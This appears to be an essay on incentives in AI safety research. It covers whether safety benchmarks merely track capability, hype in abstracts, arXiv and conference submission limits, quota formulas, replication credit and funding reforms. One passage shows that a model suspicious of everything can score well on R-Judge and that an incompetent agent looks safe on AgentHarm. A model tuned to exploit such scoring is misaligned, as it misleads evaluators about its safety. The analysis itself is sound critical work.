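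The finding also applies less to research papers than to company announcements. A researcher who tests a new defence usually compares the same model with and without it, so a difference in model size can't explain the result. Ren and colleagues reply that this practice tends to weaken once a benchmark becomes popular. They also suggest that some researchers describe capability work as safety to attract grants. That would be direct evidence that researchers follow money, but Ren and colleagues offer it as an explanation and did not count how often it happens.

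#### What later tests found

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 newer models. General knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they added more models, the last two figures became −0.16 and 0.34, though both changes could be due to chance. Whether a safety measure follows capability therefore seems to depend on the measure and perhaps on the set of models, which supports Ren and colleagues' advice to report the correlation for each new benchmark. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, also finds that capability and safety improve together only partly. It notes that safety training reduced vulnerability much more than would be expected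 from general scaling.

Wang and colleagues also show how easily results from a small set of models can mislead. With seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Among random groups of seven drawn from those 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

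Some benchmarks reward behaviour that isn't safe at all. On R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and says which were unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, 52.7% of its warnings are correct. Its score is

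2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

That beats five of the 21 real models. A developer could therefore raise a low score by making a model suspicious of everything.

A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. Wang and colleagues point out that AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. The model with the best AgentHarm score in their main comparison, Llama-3.1-8B, had the second-lowest score on difficult science questions. Someone would have to read its answers to find out whether it refused the harmful tasks or tried some of them and failed.

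### Does strong language reveal hype?

Authors can also exaggerate through their choice of words. Researchers usually measure this by counting words that often promote research, such as "robust" or "meaningful". *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) counted 139 such adjectives in 901,717 abstracts of successful applications to the US National Institutes of Health from 1985 to 2020, and found that 130 of them became more common.

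The funder's language changed too. In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)* (2022), the same three researchers examined the agency's funding announcements after commentators asked whether the agency was partly responsible. *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts* reports that 138 of the 139 words became more common in those announcements, and 133 became more common in papers from research the agency funded. Applicants may copy the announcements, or everyone may be following the same change in style. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* suggests that biomedical researchers may reuse wording from their funding applications when they write up the results, since they spend an estimated 20 to 34 days on each application.

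Counting listed words per 100 words is fairer than counting the abstracts that contain at least one, because a longer abstract has more room for them. In orthopaedic surgery, the share of abstracts with at least one listed word rose from 67% in 1985 to 93% in 2020. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) uses the rate per 100 words and finds that it rose from 1.10 to 1.69 in NeurIPS abstracts between 2015 and 2024, or from about two listed words to more than three in a 200-word abstract. The rate grew far more slowly in arXiv papers outside machine learning.

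The gap between machine learning and other fields widened faster after late 2022, when chatbots that help people write became widely available, so some of the increase may come from these tools rather than from researchers' ambitions. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) examines exaggerated language and AI use together in 17 million abstracts from all disciplines, a better way to separate the two than looking at either alone.

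No published study appears to measure promotional language in AI safety papers specifically, and the standard list of promotional words would work badly there. "Robust" is one of the words whose use grew most in orthopaedic abstracts, where it can make a study sound more rigorous. In AI safety, it is often a technical term for a model that withstands attacks or unusual inputs, so a simple word count would wrongly flag papers on adversarial robustness as promotional.

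In medicine too, the same adjective can be promotional in one sentence and not in another. *Hype or not?* (2025) gives "meticulous" as an example, and finds that written guidelines help people classify such words reliably and that software trained on their answers gives promising results. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026) uses language models to find and classify promotional passages in the introductions of papers. Either method would suit AI safety better than a fixed list of words, as long as people who know the field checked a sample.

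Some strong words are appropriate to the subject. A researcher who studies whether AI could help someone start a pandemic can reasonably write "catastrophic", because the word describes the danger and doesn't necessarily exaggerate the paper's contribution. "Our groundbreaking defence eliminates this threat" is a claim about the contribution, and a reader can compare it with the results. If the defence stopped 60% of attacks on one small model, the sentence is hype even if the threat is serious.

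A useful audit would record whether each strong word describes the problem or the paper's own work, and check claims about the work against the evidence in the paper. It should also compare safety papers with other machine learning papers from the same conference and year, since language has become stronger across the whole field. If safety papers used more dramatic words only for the dangers, their subject would be the more likely explanation. If they also made bigger claims for similar results, the case that safety researchers were overselling their work would be much stronger.

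## What could reduce hype and gaming, and have the remedies worked?

To reduce hype and gaming, editors, conference organisers and funders can limit how many papers people submit, change how they judge researchers, change how they give out money, or publish better information about who funds what. Most recent reforms in AI research limit submissions, which addresses padding but does little about the choice of topics. None has run long enough to measure its effect on AI safety, so most of the evidence comes from other sciences.

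### Limits on submissions

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new papers per calendar month and three submissions in progress at once. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, which relies on volunteers. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

arXiv had already tried narrower measures. Gault (2026) reports that in January it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one, where an academic email address had previously been enough. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop. According to CERN Courier, arXiv asks some suspended authors to submit work that has passed peer review elsewhere, and typically lifts all restrictions after three such papers.

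Despite the limit, Times Higher Education reported a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September. Because October is a day longer, the number per day rose by only about 1%. Growth had averaged nearly 3% a month over the previous two years, so the limit may have slowed submissions slightly, or the difference may be noise. Conference deadlines also move papers between months, and nobody knows how many papers would have been submitted in October without the limit.

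Even a well-enforced limit might barely reduce total submissions. Suppose 1,000 people submit five papers each in a month when arXiv receives 40,000, and nobody else submits more than two. Limiting those 1,000 people to two each would remove 3,000 papers, or 7.5%, and at the recent rate submissions grow by more than that in three months. arXiv's Thomas Dietterich says good papers can be delayed for days or weeks because moderators are busy with bad ones. The wait for moderation would therefore be a better test of the limit than the number of submissions, which could keep rising even if the limit helps.

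The limit is easy to get around because it applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to the co-authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different members submit their papers. Avasthi (2026) points out that a paper mill can do the same. Five people taking turns can submit 120 papers a year, more than the 113 that made Kevin Zhu notorious.

People without co-authors have no such option. Avasthi expects the limit to affect, for example, a student posting thesis chapters and a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work. Independent researchers are in a similar position and may also struggle to find an endorser. Avasthi objects that arXiv applied the limit to every field, although its own adviser blames a small share of authors, and that arXiv set no conditions for lifting the limit.

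Papers that authors withdraw before arXiv announces them do not count towards the limit, but rejected papers do. Counting rejections gives authors a reason to hold back anything a moderator might find too narrow, which could include the negative results that a field needs to abandon a bad idea. Avasthi would instead speed up papers that come with their data, code and version history, since these are easy for honest researchers to attach and hard to fake in bulk. That would help with fabricated papers, but less with thin but genuine ones, which also have real data.

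### A quota that counts co-authors

Counting a paper toward every co-author's submission limit stops co-authors from taking turns as the counted author. But once a professor reaches the limit, students can't submit papers written with that professor, even if they have submitted nothing else. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026) proposes a quota in which a paper with more authors uses less of each author's allowance. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has used a quota of this kind since July 2026.

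Each author starts with a budget equal to the number of papers they could submit alone. In the simplest version of the rule, a paper with a authors costs each of them

cost = 1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a)

A solo paper counts as 1 submission for its author, a paper with two authors counts as 0.67 for each, and one with nine authors counts as 0.35 for each. The formula comes from a model of how much credit the lead author gets for a joint paper, which an earlier researcher checked against surveys in several fields. The count shrinks at the same rate as the credit, so a lead author who adds names to every paper can submit more papers but gets the same total credit.

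Organisers who want to be more generous to large teams can add a power p between 0 and 1:

cost = 1 / (1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … + 1/aᵖ)

TMLR's settings allow two papers for someone who always writes alone and nine for someone whose papers all have nine authors. These limits correspond to a p of about 0.54. Shah warns that padding the author list can benefit an author whenever p is below 1. The table shows how much a lead author gains from padding if they have a budget of 2 and would earn 2 units of credit by writing alone.

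| Rule | Cost of a nine-author paper to each author | Nine-author papers allowed | Lead author's total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 1 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Shah's simplest version (p = 1) | 0.35 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| TMLR's settings (p ≈ 0.54) | 0.22 | 9 | 3.2 |
| Cost divided equally (p = 0) | 0.11 | 18 | 6.4 |

Under TMLR's settings, adding eight names to every paper raises the lead author's credit by about 59%, but only if the lead author can find eight people with unused quota. Two authors who add each other to their solo papers end up worse off, because the two papers then use 2.37 units of their combined quota instead of 2.

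The calculation also assumes that employers give less credit for a paper with nine authors. If a university just counts papers, as Ben's did in the earlier example, padding is worthwhile under every rule in the table except the fixed limit.

### Conference limits

Many conferences set a fixed limit on submissions per author. Shah lists limits of 25 at the computer vision conferences CVPR and ICCV, and 12 a year at the database conference VLDB. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* says the language-processing association ACL is considering limits for the first time.

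High limits on papers per author affect very few people. ICLR will allow each author up to 20 papers in 2027, and fewer than 0.2% of its authors exceeded that number in 2026. The organisers find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they chose a high number because junior researchers can't always control which papers their supervisor joins.

ICLR's other new rule will probably matter more. Each author may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. Qualifying generally requires having published at a major AI conference. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review, and reviewers accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. About 40% of the papers without a qualified reviewer had an author who submitted several such papers, so the rule would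 have affected at most 8% of all submissions. It would have removed fewer, since each author could keep one.

The rule targets weak papers, but it also affects people from other fields. A philosopher or security researcher with a long record elsewhere could count as a new author. AI safety draws on such people more than most areas of machine learning do, so the rule might make its conference papers look even more computational. People could get around the rule by offering authorship to someone who qualifies but did none of the work. ICLR says it is watching for this practice. If it became common, it would also make studies of who works with whom less reliable, because some listed co-authors would not have worked together.

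How a conference enforces its limit on papers per author also affects how many it rejects. *Accept More, Reject Less* (Li, Song and Zhang, 2025) criticises conferences that reject excess papers in order of ID number. Suppose the limit is 25 and two authors have 26 papers each, including one they wrote together. Rejecting the joint paper brings both within the limit, but going by ID number may mean rejecting two. On 11 years of ICLR data, choosing more carefully which papers to reject avoided up to 19% of these rejections. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao, Li and colleagues) proposes a method that also spreads the rejections more fairly among authors.

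JPART, a public administration journal, has a submission limit aimed more directly at weak papers. An author may submit three manuscripts a year, but only two if the editors reject both without review.

None of these limits rewards researchers for choosing more important problems. They could strengthen fashions, because a researcher with only two slots may save them for the papers that reviewers are most likely to welcome. Shah cites some evidence that authors can identify their best papers, although co-authors don't always agree. But the best paper for an author's career may be one more result on a popular benchmark.

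### Credit for replications and negative results

Replications can show whether a surge of papers rests on a real result, but researchers get little credit for them. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* explains that machine learning mainly rewards novelty, and a replication offers no new architecture, record score or dataset. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which Joelle Pineau started in 2018, has tried to change this. At first, participants picked a published paper and tried to reproduce it. The challenge moved publication to TMLR in 2023, held its own conference in 2025 and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026.

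NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* welcomes confirmations, partial replications and failures. A paper must first pass review at TMLR. According to TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, reviewers there judge whether claims are technically correct rather than relying on more subjective measures. Authors then present the paper at NeurIPS in Sydney in December 2026, but it belongs to TMLR's proceedings, not NeurIPS's. How much this distinction matters depends on whether hiring committees treat it as a NeurIPS paper.

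The track covers claims from leading machine learning conferences and journals since 2025. Much influential safety research appears on forums or company websites, so a team checking one of those results might not qualify. Replicators also need room in their TMLR quota, unless the journal exempts them.

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on how language models work internally, runs a smaller challenge that suits interpretability well. The organizers ask participants to compare published methods with simple or even random alternatives, and to test whether findings hold on other datasets and languages. A challenge like this might have exposed the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders sooner.

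Which replications get rewarded also affects what people report. EASE's *Call for Papers*, for a software engineering conference, says that only confirming an earlier result is not enough. This saves space for more informative work, but it gives replicators a reason to look for a failure or add something new. But if all confirmations are welcome, people can earn credit with little effort by rerunning public code, and AI tools keep reducing that effort. A fair reward would depend on how hard the replication tested the claim, for example by trying it on a model the original paper didn't use.

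Psychology offers better evidence that changing the rules can get negative results published. In a registered report, a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the findings whatever they are. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose this format for hypotheses they already doubt. The format also relies on honesty, since researchers could run the experiment first and submit the plan afterwards, which would be very tempting for AI experiments that take an afternoon.

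### Judging people by a few papers

If a hiring committee reads only a candidate's three best papers, Ben gains nothing by splitting one study into five papers, and each may look weaker. He would do better to publish the study as one paper.

Britain has changed what it rewards in the national assessments that help determine university funding, and Henk Moed (2008) studied how researchers responded. When the 1992 assessment asked for total publication counts, British scientists published substantially more. When the 1996 assessment shifted the emphasis from quantity to quality, they gradually published more in highly cited journals. Before the next assessment, universities got more of their staff counted as active researchers by having them write papers together, but the total number of papers those staff produced did not increase.

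Moed's study has no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. Still, it suggests that researchers respond to evaluation rules, and that a new rule redirects gaming rather than ending it. Judging researchers on only a few papers would probably reduce padding in AI safety. It would not reduce the pull of fashionable topics if committees took a NeurIPS acceptance as proof of quality, because researchers would then choose topics that NeurIPS reviewers like.

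To avoid this, the committee has to read the papers. With 100 applicants, three papers each and an hour per paper, one reader needs 300 hours. AI could do the reading, but *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording an abstract can raise the scores AI reviewers give. A faster solution is to shortlist ten people and read only their papers, although the committee must then make the shortlist without using paper counts.

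### Changing how funders choose

Funders can directly influence which topics researchers choose, most simply by announcing grants for a neglected problem, perhaps one that experts rank highly. The Swedish study of targeted grants gives some reason for optimism, because even rejected applicants moved slightly towards the funder's topic.

Applicants can respond by describing what they already do in the words of the call. A funder can check for this by comparing each winner's later papers with both the proposal and the winner's earlier work. The larger risk is that the list is wrong. A big foundation's call can create the kind of funding-driven surge that the foundation itself would otherwise criticise, and if other funders copy the list, they repeat the mistake.

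#### Longer support for people

One-year grants and short fellowships encourage researchers to choose problems that yield quick papers. Funding a researcher for five years lets them work on something that may fail.

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared life scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people for several years and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on standard NIH grants. The institute's scientists produced many more highly cited papers and moved further into new topics. They also produced more flops, judged against their own earlier work, which is consistent with taking more risks.

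The institute picks exceptional people and supports them generously, so some of the difference may come from selection or from the amount of money. The scheme could also fail in AI safety if the funder renewed support by counting papers, because recipients would return to low-risk projects. A funder that chooses people by their record will mostly choose those who succeeded under the old incentives. Long support is also riskier in a field where a new model can make a research plan obsolete within months, although a grant to a person lets them change the plan.

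#### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers fund the clearly excellent proposals, reject the clearly poor ones and draw lots among the rest. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots among proposals too close to the funding line to separate.

Suppose 30 borderline proposals compete for ten grants, and 15 of the proposals are on a fashionable topic. If reviewers like that topic, they may give it nine grants, whereas a lottery would give it about five. However, reviewers still decide which proposals enter the lottery, so an unfashionable idea that they all dislike is still excluded.

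Applicants can improve their odds in a lottery by submitting more proposals, so a lottery works best with a limit on applications. Some funders already limit applications for other reasons. Shah notes that the NIH has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead researcher since September 2025. The European Research Council tightened its rules on resubmission in 2026, when its panels were handling over 250 proposals each, but partly reversed the change after researchers objected. A funder that uses both a lottery and a limit must also decide whether a proposal that lost only by chance should count toward the applicant's limit.

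Unlike any other funding reform, a lottery also produces evidence on whether research follows money. Only chance separates winners from losers in the draw, so a later difference in their topics would be good evidence of the money's effect. With 100 winners and 100 losers, an investigator could reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The shift among applicants in the Swedish study was only 0.12, so detecting a similar effect would require combining results from several rounds.

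#### More funders

A wider range of funders would protect a field from one organisation's mistakes. In 2025, Coefficient Giving supplied about four-fifths of the money from the three largest philanthropic funders in Manifund's list, although some of the totals overlap. Researchers whose topics Coefficient Giving considers unpromising have few other funders of similar size to approach.

There is little direct evidence that having more funders broadens the range of topics. The closest study is about the influence of star scientists rather than funders. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) found that after star life scientists died unexpectedly early, researchers who had never worked with them began publishing more in the same area, and these newcomers' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Established figures can evidently keep newcomers out, perhaps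 without meaning to. It is reasonable to suspect that a dominant funder does the same, but the study doesn't test that.

Adding funders helps only if they make independent decisions. Ten foundations that use the same advisers, or pass money to one another, may make much the same choices as a single foundation. New funders also have their own interests, so a company may prefer research that improves its products, and a government may prefer work on national security. Giving several small funders different briefs, such as replication, long-term harms to users and unpopular theory, would be more useful than having them all look for the best proposals overall.

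### An open record of grants and papers

Many disputes about AI safety remain unsettled because nobody can trace funding to the research it supported. Estimates of interpretability funding, for example, depend on whether they include one startup's investment. An open record would link each grant to its topic, the people it paid, the papers they wrote and what became of the results.

The NIH already does part of this. Its public database, RePORTER, lists grants alongside the papers that acknowledge them. A version for AI safety would also need to cover forum posts, company reports and fellowships, and it would need four additions:

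- a separate number for each study, so that five papers from one experiment count as one piece of research
- the dates when the funder announced, awarded and paid the grant, to show whether money came before the papers
- replications and failed replications, linked to the original claim
- later use, such as a company running the method before it releases a model

The basic record would be cheap. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 3,813 safety papers that the arXiv search found for 2025 would take about 1,270 hours. Having a second person check a fifth of them would bring the total to roughly 1,530 hours, or about $76,000 at $50 an hour. Software, maintenance and entering grants would add to this, but even $500,000 a year would be about 0.14% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. Language models could do much of the first pass, with people checking a sample.

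Later use would be harder to record, because someone has to ask engineers what they run, and companies may not answer. Salaries are the other large gap. A company might refuse to publish its budget but agree to disclose how many people work on each agenda. Without at least those headcounts, the record would be most complete for researchers who depend on grants and would miss many of the best-funded teams.

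The record should also cover rejected applications, without which the Swedish study would have been impossible. These should not be public, but approved researchers could use them under a confidentiality agreement.

Once people's grants depend on the record, they will try to look good in it. If a foundation ranks teams by papers per grant, a team can list its grant number on papers the grant didn't pay for. If teams get credit when others later use their work, a friend at a company can run a tool once and report that the company uses it. Newcomers may also use the record to see where the money is going and follow it, which would strengthen the behaviour the record was meant to reveal.

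The people running it can make this harder by leaving out scores and rankings, which funders would be tempted to use without reading further. They can also check a random sample of entries each year by asking the researchers for evidence. They should keep every earlier version too, so that if a team relabels its old projects to match a foundation's new call, anyone can see the change by comparing versions.
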